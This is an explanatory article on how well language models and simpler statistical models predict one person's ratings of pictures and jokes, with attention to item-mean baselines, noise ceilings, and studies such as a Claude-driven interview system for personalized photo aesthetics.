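# Can language models predict an individual person's judgments of beauty and humor?

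## What does it mean to predict one person's taste?

A person's taste is the pattern in their judgments about things people disagree on, such as which pictures are beautiful and which jokes are funny. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate a set of items, for instance from 1 ("not funny at all") to 7 ("very funny"). An item is any one thing to judge, like a picture, a joke, or a survey question. Predicting someone's taste means guessing their ratings before they give them.

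Film sites and online shops have made such guesses for decades with recommender systems, programs that infer what a customer will like from the recorded choices of many customers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer another method. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including film reviews, arguments about art, and jokes along with the reactions they got, so a model could learn a lot about what people in general enjoy. It is harder to predict how one person's taste differs from that of people in general, and the most common ways of scoring a model don't measure this ability separately.

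### Five ways to put the question

The simplest prompt contains the joke and the rating scale but nothing about the person. A researcher can add a profile, a short description of the person with details such as age, education and personality scores. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), a study of picture ratings, tests a model whose only information about the person is such a profile. Few-shot prompting instead puts some of the person's past judgments into the prompt. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026), the prompt includes the full text of up to 15 jokes that a user rated highly and up to 10 that the user disliked.

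A digital twin is a language model given extensive data about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building such twins, contains the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. Fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt. Further training on people's own answers adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

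Prompts for this task tend to end with the same kind of request, whatever comes before it. For example, the prompt in *MemoryCD* (2026), a test that uses shoppers' review histories, requires "a single integer between 1 and 5" and no other text.

### What a rating is made of

Suppose Ana gives a joke 6 out of 7. Some of that 6 is due to the joke, which nearly everyone likes. Some may be due to Ana's habit of handing out high marks. Some reflects how well this joke suits her in particular, and the rest is the accident of the moment: a good mood, or a finger that slipped from 5 to 6. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, write each answer as a sum of these parts:

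rating = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average rating that people give to the item. Everything after it makes up the person's deviation, their rating minus the item mean. With p for the person and i for the item, the same formula reads

R(p, i) = M(i) + P(p) + T(p, i) + E(p, i)

M depends only on the joke, and P only on the person. T, the person-by-item signal, is the stable part of the deviation specific to this pairing of person and joke, and it represents individual taste. E is noise. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) divides film ratings into the same four parts and treats the viewer's mood, their company and the evening they watched the film as noise.

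It is less clear how to interpret P. A person who rates everything high may enjoy everything more, or may just favor the upper end of the scale. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) leaves the question open and calculates its results under both assumptions.

T and E both vary with the person and the item, so a single round of ratings cannot separate them. If Ana rates a joke two points higher than her habits and its popularity would suggest, the difference may reflect her taste or just her mood that evening. Separating the two requires a retest, in which the same people judge the same items again later. The part of a deviation that recurs reflects taste. Leder and colleagues had participants rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces, then rate them all again a week later.

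### Three people and three jokes

Ana, Ben and Chloe rate three jokes on the 1 to 7 scale.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Joke B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Joke C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The item-mean baseline predicts 5, 3 and 2 for everybody, using no information about the person. It misses by 1, 0 and 1 points on joke A, by 2, 0 and 2 on joke B, and by 0, 1 and 1 on joke C. The errors total 8 points over nine ratings, so the mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual ratings) is 0.89. Many studies convert this error into an "accuracy" by dividing it by the largest possible error, here 6 points, and subtracting the result from one. The baseline's accuracy is 85%, even though it predicts a 3 on joke B for both Ana, who finds the joke dreadful, and Chloe, who finds it rather good.

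The example makes the baseline look better than it should, because the mean includes each person's own rating. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by averaging only the other participants' ratings. Excluding the person's own rating makes a large difference with three raters (the error rises to 1.33 and the accuracy falls to 78%), but it would make almost none with several hundred.

A correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Whether it is a safer score depends on which lists are compared. If we compare the baseline's 5, 3, 2 with each person's three ratings, the correlation is 0.87 for Ana, 0.98 for Ben and 0.33 for Chloe, an average of 0.73. The baseline scores well because all three people find joke A funnier than joke C, and any predictor that can tell a good joke from a bad one will benefit too. The same problem arises in research on how well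 people judge each other's personalities. Most people resemble the average person, so a judge who describes the average person will seem perceptive about almost anyone. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* therefore separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowledge of the typical person, from distinctive accuracy, which concerns the individual.

Correlating across people within one joke fixes this problem. For joke B, the three real ratings are 1, 3 and 5, and the baseline predicts 3, 3 and 3. Because the baseline's predictions don't vary, the correlation is undefined and the baseline gets no credit. A model that predicted 2, 3 and 4 would get a perfect correlation of 1, because it puts the three people in the right order with the right relative spacing, even though two of its predictions are off by a point. Studies of digital twins now sometimes report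 both kinds of correlation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the correlation across people "item-level correlation" and the correlation across items "participant-profile correlation."

Correlating within an item can also give a high score to a model that uses only each person's average rating. Chloe's ratings average 4, and Ana's and Ben's average 3. A model given only these averages would predict the same score for Ana and Ben and a higher one for Chloe on every joke. Its predictions would correlate at 0.87 with the real ratings of jokes B and C but at −0.87 with those of joke A, so its average correlation over many jokes would be lower than B and C alone suggest. It would have captured the person signal but nothing about which jokes Chloe likes. To isolate T, a researcher has to remove the person's average as well as the item's.

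Using data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, Chen and colleagues found that a film's average rating correlated at 0.25 with the ratings members later gave. The correlation fell to 0.01 once they removed what the film's and the member's averages already explained. Ahn and colleagues use de-meaned R², the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations from the item means, calculated over all pairs of people and items. This score still includes differences between people's average ratings, so they measure the recovery of the person signal and the person-by-item signal separately.

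### What a model has to beat

A score means little until something else has attempted the same predictions. The three jokes give a rough ranking of the cheap alternatives:

| Comparator | Mean absolute error | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| A random whole number from 1 to 7 | 2.19 | 63% |
| One other person's rating | 1.78 | 70% |
| Always answering 4 | 1.56 | 74% |
| The mean of the other two people's ratings | 1.33 | 78% |

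None of these baselines uses any information about the person whose rating is being predicted. Random guessing is right 63% of the time in this sense, which is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure reported without a baseline. Another person's rating does worse here than a constant 4, because it also reflects that person's own taste and mood. Averaging over people cancels much of this out, so the item's mean rating is the baseline that matters for any claim about individuals.

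Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents. Only six of the papers compared the model's predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, and none of the six reported the item-mean baseline.

Baselines that use information about the person are harder to beat. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), people studied interview summaries and a stranger's ratings of 255 images, then predicted that stranger's ratings of 45 more. Chen and colleagues let members predict their own rating of a film they had not yet seen. These predictions were off by 0.61 stars on average, compared with 0.86 when the film's mean rating was used as the prediction. *Undertone* (2026), a study of picture taste, includes a useful control that replaces the person's ratings with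 those of randomly chosen other people. If the predictions stay just as good, the person's own ratings gave no advantage.

The highest benchmark is the retest, the person's own answer on another day. Many studies report a model's accuracy as a percentage of retest accuracy. But in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of one such test, the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each item for everyone, reached 92.6% of retest accuracy. A model could therefore be "90% as accurate as people are about themselves" without any information about the individual.

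### A model that predicted people better than other people did

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) use a comparator that is too weak to support a claim about individuals, and they are careful to avoid making such a claim. They started from 28 short biographies of fictional people, varied details such as income and age at death, and showed Americans two at a time with the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" About 2,900 people made almost 30,000 choices. Those who returned about four weeks later saw one of their earlier pairs again. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American, with no other information about the respondent.

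When two people judged the same pair, they made the same choice 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). People matched their own earlier choices 74% of the time (0.49).

So the model's choice predicted a stranger's preference better than another person's choice did. But the model had no information about the stranger, so apart from some randomness in its answers, it would make the same prediction for a nurse in Ohio and a retired farmer in Texas.

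Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. People behave as if they answer at random 30% of the time, and on an average pair, 20% of them truly prefer the less popular life. One respondent's choice is therefore an unreliable measure of what people generally want. GPT-5.4 behaves as if it answers at random only 6% to 9% of the time, and it correctly predicts the majority's preference on an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs, with margins of error that include 100%. Its guess at the majority view is therefore more informative than one respondent's choice.

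They also tested whether GPT-5.4 did better when given facts about the respondent. They first supplied age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk and long life. For direct answers, the correlation was 0.33 without any of these facts, 0.33 with the first set and 0.36 with both. For reasoned answers, it was 0.36, 0.36 and 0.33. The extra facts changed GPT-5.4's choices, but the new choices fitted the respondents no better overall. They write that whether language models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish".

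The study could not test the item mean directly, because it spread its choices over 21,270 distinct pairs, fewer than two choices per pair. But we can estimate how well the item mean would do. Two people's choices have only the consensus in common, so a predictor that matched the consensus exactly would correlate with either person at the square root of 0.22, the correlation between two people, or about 0.47. This estimate is rough, because the 0.22 has a standard error of 0.04, but it is well above GPT-5.4's 0.36. This suggests that the model predicts a person's choices better than another person's choices do, but worse than the item mean would.

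### Why noise sets a ceiling

Suppose Ana's settled opinion of joke A is 6, but she rates it 5 or 7 depending on her mood. The best possible prediction is 6, and it is off by one point every time. More data about Ana's taste would not reduce that error. People who work on recommender systems call this limit the magic barrier, and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) develops ways to calculate it for different measures of accuracy.

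For deviations from the item mean the limit takes a simple form. Let V stand for the variance of each part, that is, how widely it spreads:

stable share = (V of P + V of T) / (V of P + V of T + V of E)

If the noise is unrelated to the predictions, no predictor's squared correlation with people's deviations can exceed the stable share. Researchers can measure this share directly by asking people to rate the same items twice. A person's two ratings of an item have only the signal in common, so the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share. It was about 61% in the survey answers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed.

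The highest correlation a predictor can reach is the square root of the retest correlation, which is higher than the retest correlation itself. The retest correlation is the limit for a second rater who is as noisy as the first, but a good predictor need not be noisy. Chen and colleagues call their retest figure "a reference, not a ceiling" because a forecast of someone's stable taste can match their next rating more closely than one noisy rating from years ago does.

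The ceiling also depends on whether the model is predicting one person's ratings or a crowd's average. It is usually far higher for the average, because averaging removes most of the noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates such a ceiling for average ratings of how authentic an image looks. A model could come close to that ceiling and still predict a given viewer's ratings poorly.

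A person's ceiling also depends on the retest and on what information the predictor has. A retest makes taste look more stable than it is if people remember their first answers and repeat them, and less stable if their taste changes between tests. A predictor given Ana's mood that evening could explain some of what a retest counts as noise.

With those reservations, the life-stories study allows a rough estimate of how much knowing a person's taste could improve predictions. People's choices correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.49, so predictions based on perfect knowledge of a person's settled preferences would correlate with their choices at about 0.70. Without information about the person, predictions could reach at most about 0.47, even with perfect knowledge of the consensus.

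## How much do people differ in what they find beautiful or funny?

Two people who rate the same pictures tend to agree only weakly. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* reports agreement in two public datasets of photographs, PARA and EVA, and one of paintings, LAPIS. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two people's ratings agree at 0.47 in PARA, 0.22 in EVA and 0.19 in LAPIS. The average ratings of two separate groups agree far better, at 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84.

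Both sets of figures describe the same ratings. If single ratings agree at r, the averages of two groups of k people should agree at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 23 people rated each LAPIS painting. With k = 23 and r = 0.19, the formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for a painting's mean rating. So a dataset's mean ratings can be very reliable even when one viewer's rating poorly predicts another's.

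The low figures for single ratings come from a one-way intraclass correlation, which counts every difference between two raters of an image as disagreement, including noise and a rater's general tendency to score high or low. They therefore don't measure how much individual taste there is to predict. In these datasets, that tendency, measured as a rater's average deviation on other images, explains 18% to 31% of the variation in deviations. The rest is a mixture of individual taste and noise.

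### How much of the disagreement is taste?

The retest by Leder and colleagues separates taste from noise for abstract paintings and faces. These are the shares for the participants who rated by their own taste:

| Part of a rating | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Person signal | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Person-by-item signal | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

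Small differences between the two sessions make up the remainder. Leaving out the noise, Leder and colleagues put private taste (the person-by-item signal) at about 75% for abstract paintings and 40% for faces. Shared taste (the item mean) accounts for the rest. Hönekopp, who introduced the method in 2006, had found roughly equal shares of private and shared taste in faces.

As a rough estimate, these shares suggest that knowing a person's taste could improve predictions much more for abstract paintings than for faces. Suppose we correlate predictions with one person's ratings across many items, so the person's average rating doesn't affect the result. For abstract paintings, perfect knowledge of each painting's average rating across people would give a correlation of about 0.43, and adding perfect knowledge of the person's taste would raise it to 0.86. For faces, the correlation would rise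 from 0.71 to 0.89.

The study had a narrow sample of 95 women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students in Vienna and none of them art experts, and the faces they judged were all male. The choice of pictures also affects the result. If all the paintings in a set have about the same general appeal, their average ratings barely differ and taste looks more private than it is. Leder and colleagues therefore picked paintings and faces that covered a wide range of ratings from an earlier group.

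They also told half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each item as other people would. This group's average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for abstract paintings. People apparently know the common standard for an attractive face, but have a much vaguer idea of which abstract paintings others like.

How much people differ depends on the question they are asked as well as the item they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for personal differences in judgment.

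People agree even less about jokes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gathers published agreement figures on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Funniness ratings agreed at 0.12 in a collection of 10,000 texts, each with 20 raters, and at 0.16 in a set of 27,282 tweets. Careless raters are probably not the main reason, because ratings of offensiveness in the first collection agreed at 0.52. Expertise may not help much, since three comedians who judged the originality of 240 jokes agreed at only 0.19.

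*Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023) cites a study of why funniness ratings vary. Differences between raters accounted for more of the variation than differences between jokes. The pairing of a particular rater with a particular joke accounted for more than either, though its share may include noise.

### A small model that infers a person from 20 ratings

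Percentages like these measure how much people differ, but not in what way. To study how they differ, Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used a small statistical model, not a language model, to reanalyze ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Six of the datasets cover faces, two cover photographs, one covers artworks and one covers jokes.

Higashi distinguishes three ways in which tastes could differ. Suppose most people prefer figurative paintings, which depict recognizable things, to abstract ones. First, people may share this preference but differ in its strength, so Ana may prefer figurative paintings strongly and Ben only slightly. Second, some people, like Chloe, may prefer abstract paintings. Third, a person may love a particular painting for reasons unrelated to any general preference.

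The model describes each item with eight numbers. For pictures, it derives them from CLIP, a program that turns images into lists of numbers. For jokes, it combines a numerical summary of the text with numbers learned from the ratings. The model describes each person with only four numbers. An encoder, a small neural network, works these out from a handful of the person's judgments, taken in any order. A second network turns the four numbers into eight weights, one for each of the item's numbers, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

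predicted rating = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + w8 × f8 + b

Here f1 to f8 describe the item, w1 to w8 are the person's weights, and b is a constant. Higashi compared four versions, each with more freedom than the one before:

- The population model gives everyone the same weights.
- The reweighting model multiplies each shared weight by a positive number for each person. If the shared weight on "figurative" is 0.5, Ana's can be 2 and Ben's 0.1, but Chloe's cannot be −0.5.
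- The reversal model allows any weights, including negative ones, so it can represent Chloe.
- The offset model adds a separate correction for each item.

If a version predicts as well as those with more freedom, it has enough freedom to describe how people in the dataset differ, at least as far as the method can detect.

Higashi split the raters into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, in rotation. For each new person, the encoder used some of their judgments, often 20, and the model predicted the rest. For ratings, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across that person's items. A habit of rating everything high doesn't affect this correlation, so any gain from knowing the person comes from the person-by-item signal. Higashi excluded the tested person's ratings from the item means; including them would have raised the baseline by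 about 0.03.

### What the model gained for faces, art, photographs and jokes

| Items (dataset) | Own ratings used | Item mean | Reweighting model | Added by allowing reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 | +0.001 |
| Faces (SCUT-FBP5500) | 500 | 0.777 | 0.778 | +0.006 |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 100 | 0.436 | 0.554 | +0.021 |
| Photographs (AADB) | 100 | 0.476 | 0.497 | +0.003 |
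| Photographs (EVA) | 100 | 0.425 | 0.443 | +0.020 |
| Jokes (Jester) | 50 | 0.341 | 0.400 | +0.004 |

The gains for faces are small. Twenty ratings of attractiveness raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.622 in the London Set. In SCUT-FBP5500, where 60 Chinese raters largely agreed with one another, even 500 ratings per person gave the reweighting model no advantage. In a different task, people looked at three faces and picked the odd one out. The reweighting model, using about 130 of a person's earlier choices, matched that person's choice 64.2% of the time, slightly more often than the majority choice of about 23 other people did (62.5%).

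The gain was largest for artworks, where the population model reached 0.432, the reweighting model 0.554 and the reversal model 0.575. With 20 ratings instead of 100, the reweighting model still reached 0.523. LAPIS raters' repeated ratings correlated at 0.71, so a perfect predictor would reach about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. By this estimate, the reversal model covered only about a third of the distance between the item mean and that ceiling.

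Reversal helped in one photograph dataset, EVA, but not reliably in the other, AADB. Higashi could rule out the number of raters as the reason for the difference but could not find the actual reason. The "item mean" in the EVA row is an estimate from the image, because the model had not encountered those photographs in training. For photographs that others had already rated, Higashi reports that the average of 30 people's ratings was a stronger predictor than the image-based model. A model can therefore improve on its own impersonal version and still predict less accurately than the item-mean baseline.

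As a second measure, Higashi tested whether the model could predict which of two items a person preferred when the population rated them almost equally, so that the item mean was useless. Guessing would be right half the time. The reweighting model was right 57% of the time for London Set faces, 56% and 66% for the two sets of photographs, 62% for artworks and 54% for jokes. The advantage over guessing is real but modest, and for jokes it is small.

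### Jokes have weak shared taste and tastes that are hard to summarize

The Jester dataset contains ratings of 150 jokes on a scale from −10 to +10, and Higashi used the 11,067 people who had rated at least 50. Differences between the jokes' average ratings account for only 8% of the variation, and 60% remains after removing both the joke's average and the person's. That leaves about 32% for differences between people's average ratings. The three shares rank in the same order in the study that Rosenbusch and Visser cite.

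For jokes, the item mean correlates with a person's ratings at only 0.34, the lowest figure for any rating task in the reanalysis. The reweighting model raised this to 0.381 with 20 of a person's ratings and to 0.400 with 50. Allowing reversal added almost nothing. The jokes give little support for the idea that when people share little taste, many of them must have opposite tastes. But the evidence is weak in both directions, because most people had rated too few jokes for the model to estimate their weights reliably.

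Collaborative filtering, the classic technique of recommender systems, is simpler and did better. It ignores what the jokes are about and uses only patterns in who liked what. If people who share Ana's unusual likes and dislikes also enjoyed a joke she hasn't rated, the method predicts that she will enjoy it more than average. This raised the correlation over the item mean by 0.06 with 20 jokes, 0.10 with 50 and 0.13 with 100. Individual taste in humor therefore has a predictable part that a few general dimensions do not capture.

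Both methods worked only for jokes that other people had already rated. Higashi found that knowing the person didn't help with jokes new to the model. The numerical summary of the text was too crude to predict even a joke's average rating well (only 0.21). For artworks, however, knowing the person helped as much with works outside the training data as with works in it.

### Some people's taste runs the opposite way

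To find out why reversal helped with artworks, Higashi estimated each LAPIS rater's weights from their ratings, without the encoder. A single direction accounted for 64% of the variation in these weights, and it corresponded closely to a preference for figurative or abstract art. On average, raters leaned toward figurative works, but 28% leaned the other way.

These raters are one end of a continuous spread of preferences, not a separate group of abstract-art lovers. The weights had a single peak, and the population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. In a normal distribution with that center, about 27% of people would fall below zero, close to the 28% observed. Simulated raters with a continuous spread reproduced the main patterns in the real data, while a simulation in which a distinct 10% had reversed tastes did not. For most of the 28%, the reversal concerned this one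 direction, and only 9.6% of all raters had weights that pointed away from the population's overall.

In EVA, 29% of raters fell on the opposite side from most people on the main dimension of taste. They disliked the natural landscapes that most people enjoy and preferred still lifes and close-ups. Higashi detected no such reversals for faces. In SCUT-FBP5500, where each person rated thousands of faces, none of the 60 raters had weights that pointed away from the population's.

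The 28% figure depends on who rates the art, however. In another dataset, XPASS-Vis, 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 7% of them preferred abstract works, compared with 17% of the LAPIS raters. Knowing the individual also improved predictions much less. The item mean correlated at 0.478 with a person's ratings, and the reversal model at only 0.508.

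Higashi tested two technical explanations for the difference. When LAPIS was cut down to 129 raters, with about as many ratings each as the students, reweighting still gave a gain of 0.093, compared with 0.028 for the students. The training data did not explain the difference either. A model trained on the students' ratings still gave the LAPIS raters a gain of 0.085, while one trained on the LAPIS ratings gave the students 0.043. The difference therefore seems to come from the raters themselves. The LAPIS raters were mostly European members of the public who answered an open call, and they varied more in how closely they followed the majority. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could be responsible, but two samples are too few to tell which.

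The students may have had individual tastes that the model missed, which would be consistent with its smaller gains. Their repeated ratings of the same artworks correlated at 0.59, so a perfect predictor could reach about 0.77. The model covered only about a tenth of the distance from the item mean to that ceiling, compared with a third for the LAPIS raters. Perhaps eight numbers cannot describe how the students' tastes differed. The ceiling is a rough estimate because it is based on only 12 repeated artworks per student.

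The students also rated fashion and landscape photographs. Those who went against the majority on art were no more likely to do so on fashion or landscapes. The tendency to agree with the majority did carry over somewhat, so disagreeing with it in one field only weakly predicts disagreeing in another.

### Inferred taste did not reveal who the person was

Higashi then checked what information the four numbers per person contained. In LAPIS, they explained 82% to 85% of the variation in how strongly people preferred abstract art. They explained 2% of the variation in self-reported interest in art and none in age. Predictions of gender based on them were correct 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

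The London Set gave a similar result. The largest difference between raters was whether they favored male or female faces, and the four numbers explained 71% of it. But using those numbers to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation was only 33% accurate, compared with 25% by chance, partly because the two largest groups, women attracted to men and men attracted to women, favored male faces to a similar degree. In two other face datasets, Higashi could infer almost nothing about the rater's race or ancestry, sex or age.

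This suggests that knowing someone's age and gender would help little in predicting the main directions of their taste. Smaller demographic differences can still exist. In EVA, for example, older raters were somewhat more likely to disagree with the majority.

All of these results come from a reanalysis of existing data with no preregistered plan. Higashi formulated the four models after analyzing the first dataset, and interpreted the pattern in artworks after seeing it. The claims about jokes are based on one dataset. No dataset had the same people rate both faces and art, so the contrast between the two may partly reflect differences between the participants. The finding that a few judgments reveal something about a person is better supported, because the reweighting model beat the population model in eight of the ten datasets.

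### What this implies for language models

A language model that receives 20 of a person's ratings now has a strong baseline to beat. With 20 ratings, Higashi's reweighting model gained 0.03 over the item mean for London Set faces, 0.09 for LAPIS artworks and 0.04 for jokes, and collaborative filtering gained 0.06 for jokes. If a language model gains less from the same ratings, its broad knowledge of art and comedy has given it no advantage over a program that describes each person with four numbers.

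Language models have the clearest opportunity to help with new jokes. Collaborative filtering cannot predict a person's reaction to a joke that nobody has rated, and Higashi's text summaries were too crude to help. A language model can process the wording, subject and type of humor, so it could in principle connect a new joke to ones a person has enjoyed.

People's own words may also help predict their judgments. In one face experiment, participants arranged faces so that those with similar apparent personalities were close together, then described how they had done it. A model that used only these descriptions predicted their arrangements better than the population's average arrangement did, with a gain of 0.017. Using the person's actual arrangements gave a gain of 0.043. Higashi reduced each description to a list of numbers, and a language model might extract more from the text itself.

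However, predictions based on a wrong idea of the person can be less accurate than predictions that ignore individual differences. In the same experiment, Higashi predicted 150 participants' arrangements using someone else's four numbers. The average correlation was 0.259, compared with 0.302 for the population's average arrangement and 0.352 with each participant's own numbers. A language model that misjudges a person could likewise do worse than the item-mean baseline.

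## Can a model predict which pictures one person will find beautiful?

A model given a few hundred of one person's ratings can predict that person's ratings of new photographs more accurately than the average of other people's ratings can. It is harder to tell how much of this advantage comes from individual taste, because the model also learns whether the person tends to rate high or low.

### From average quality to one rater's scores

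The first programs that judged photographs, in the 2000s, sorted them into high and low quality using features that researchers designed. In the 2010s, neural networks began to learn features from large collections of rated pictures, such as AVA, which holds more than 250,000 photographs from the contest site DPChallenge. The networks learned to predict each picture's average rating, a task called generic image aesthetics assessment.

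*Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2016), a survey of this work, proposed a way to fit such a network to an individual. After learning what people in general like, the network would train further on the user's own photo album, or on pictures the user had "liked" on social media. In 2017 Ren and colleagues released a dataset that recorded who had given each rating. It contains over 40,000 images and more than 200 raters, according to *Personalised aesthetics with residual adapters* (2019), which built on it. The model that Ren and colleagues trained adds two predictions together:

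predicted rating = predicted item mean + predicted deviation

A neural network learns the first part from everyone's ratings, and a simpler model learns the second from one person's, because no one person rates enough pictures to train a large network. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello et al., 2025) describes the same two stages as the standard method in what is now called personalized image aesthetics assessment.

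Much of the recent work uses PARA, a dataset of 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people, introduced in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (2022). Researchers are also trying to learn more from each rating. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) builds on the observation that some pictures provoke stronger preferences than others and therefore reveal more about a person. Its method beat earlier ones on four standard datasets.

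### A few examples helped, but more did not

*Assessing the Aesthetic Evaluation Capabilities of GPT-4 with Vision* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2024) reports an early test of a language model on this task. GPT-4 with Vision sorted photographs from the PARA dataset into low, middle and high ratings, with equal numbers in each class, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The model was right 71% of the time about a photograph's average rating. To predict one person's rating of a new photograph, it was given nine photographs of the same kind of subject with that person's ratings, and it was right 56% of the time.

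Individual taste accounts for only part of the gap between 71% and 56%, since a single rating is also much noisier than an average.

Accuracy was significantly lower without examples, but 18 or 27 examples worked no better than nine. The same researchers found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, which first had to describe the person's preferences and then predict their ratings. According to the *Supplementary Materials* (2025) for that work, accuracy across 12 people was 57% with no examples, 62% with four, 60% with 12 and 61% with 20. Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from its general standard for a good photograph. Some of the gain from examples may come from learning how a person uses the rating scale, because the examples included that person's scores.

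### A system that interviews the person first

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, combined language models with an image network and gave the system far more information about each person. They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, and had each rate 300 PARA photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs were portraits and pictures of animals, scenes, buildings and plants. Equal numbers had low, middling and high average ratings in PARA. The system could use 255 of each person's ratings to predict the other 45.

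Each person also answered 35 questions in a Japanese text chat run by two agents, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Interviewer asked the questions, such as which subjects the person liked in pictures and whether an image had ever given them goosebumps. The Analyzer summarized each answer, formed hypotheses about the preferences behind it and listed points to pursue. The agents shared a record of the conversation, so the Interviewer could base its next question on the Analyzer's notes.

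The image network was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model. Abe and colleagues trained it first on PARA's average ratings and then on the person's own. To reduce the effect of chance in training, they averaged the predictions of five trained copies.

The language models' job was to find what the network had missed. They did this in a loop:

1. Claude receives the interview notes and the photographs that the person rated highest and lowest. It proposes features, which are short verbal descriptions of something a picture may have. A feature might be "a quiet scene with no people".
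2. A cheaper model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scores how well each description fits each photograph, from 0 to 4.
3. A linear regression, which predicts a rating as a weighted sum, uses up to ten of these features to predict ratings it has not been fitted to.
4. Claude receives the five photographs that the regression underestimated most, along with the weights and the interview notes, and proposes up to three new features that might explain the errors. It then does the same for the five that the regression overestimated most.
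5. The program discards features that rarely apply or that correlate with the person's ratings at less than 0.1 in either direction. Then the next round begins.

The loop ran for ten rounds, with up to three trial regressions in each. The threshold for keeping a feature was low enough that, with about 200 training photographs, roughly one useless feature in seven would pass the correlation test by chance.

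The final step is a gradient boosting regressor, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are the feature scores and the image network's prediction:

predicted rating = G(network's prediction, feature 1, feature 2, …)

The language models supply a vocabulary for describing pictures, chosen to suit one person. The regression, not a language model, sets the weight of each description and makes the final prediction.

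### The image network did most of the work

On the 45 held-out photographs, the full system's mean absolute error was 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone. Abe and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.3% per person (p = 0.033). The system was more accurate for 21 of the 30 people and less accurate for nine. Over all 45 photographs, the gain adds up to about half a point, the smallest step on the scale. Finding the features took about six hours of computation per person.

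The appendix reports what happened when they changed the last step or left out the interview:

| Inputs to the final regression | Type of regression | Error with interview | Error without interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and image network | Gradient boosting | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Features and image network | Random forest | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Features only | Gradient boosting | 0.619 | 0.616 |
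| Features only | Random forest | 0.607 | 0.598 |
| Features only | Linear | 0.669 | 0.615 |

(A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.)

Features alone were clearly worse than the network alone. The verbal descriptions helped only as a small correction to the network's prediction, and only in nonlinear regressions. Linear regressions that included the network's prediction did slightly worse than the network alone, at 0.569 to 0.573. Gradient boosting did best of ten variants tested on the same photographs. If the researchers chose it after seeing those results, its score of 0.549 slightly overstates its accuracy.

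The table doesn't show that the interview "plays a crucial role", as Abe and colleagues conclude. Removing the interview raised the system's error by only 0.003. They base their conclusion on the system's advantage over the network, which was statistically significant with the interview but not without it (p = 0.132). The right test would compare the two versions of the system directly. When the regression used only the features, the interview made its predictions worse in every case. Claude may have proposed features that matched what people said about their taste but not their ratings.

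Although the interview added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions, participants felt that the AI understood their aesthetic preferences well, rating that statement 5.5 out of 7 on average. They gave even higher ratings to statements that the interview had taught them about their own taste.

### The gain on favorite pictures

The clearest improvement was on photographs that a person rated 5. The test's 1,350 ratings included 59 of these, on which the system's error was on average 21% lower than the network's, with a median improvement of 12%. Abe and colleagues suggest that strong appreciation depends more on what a picture means to someone, which words can capture better than an image network.

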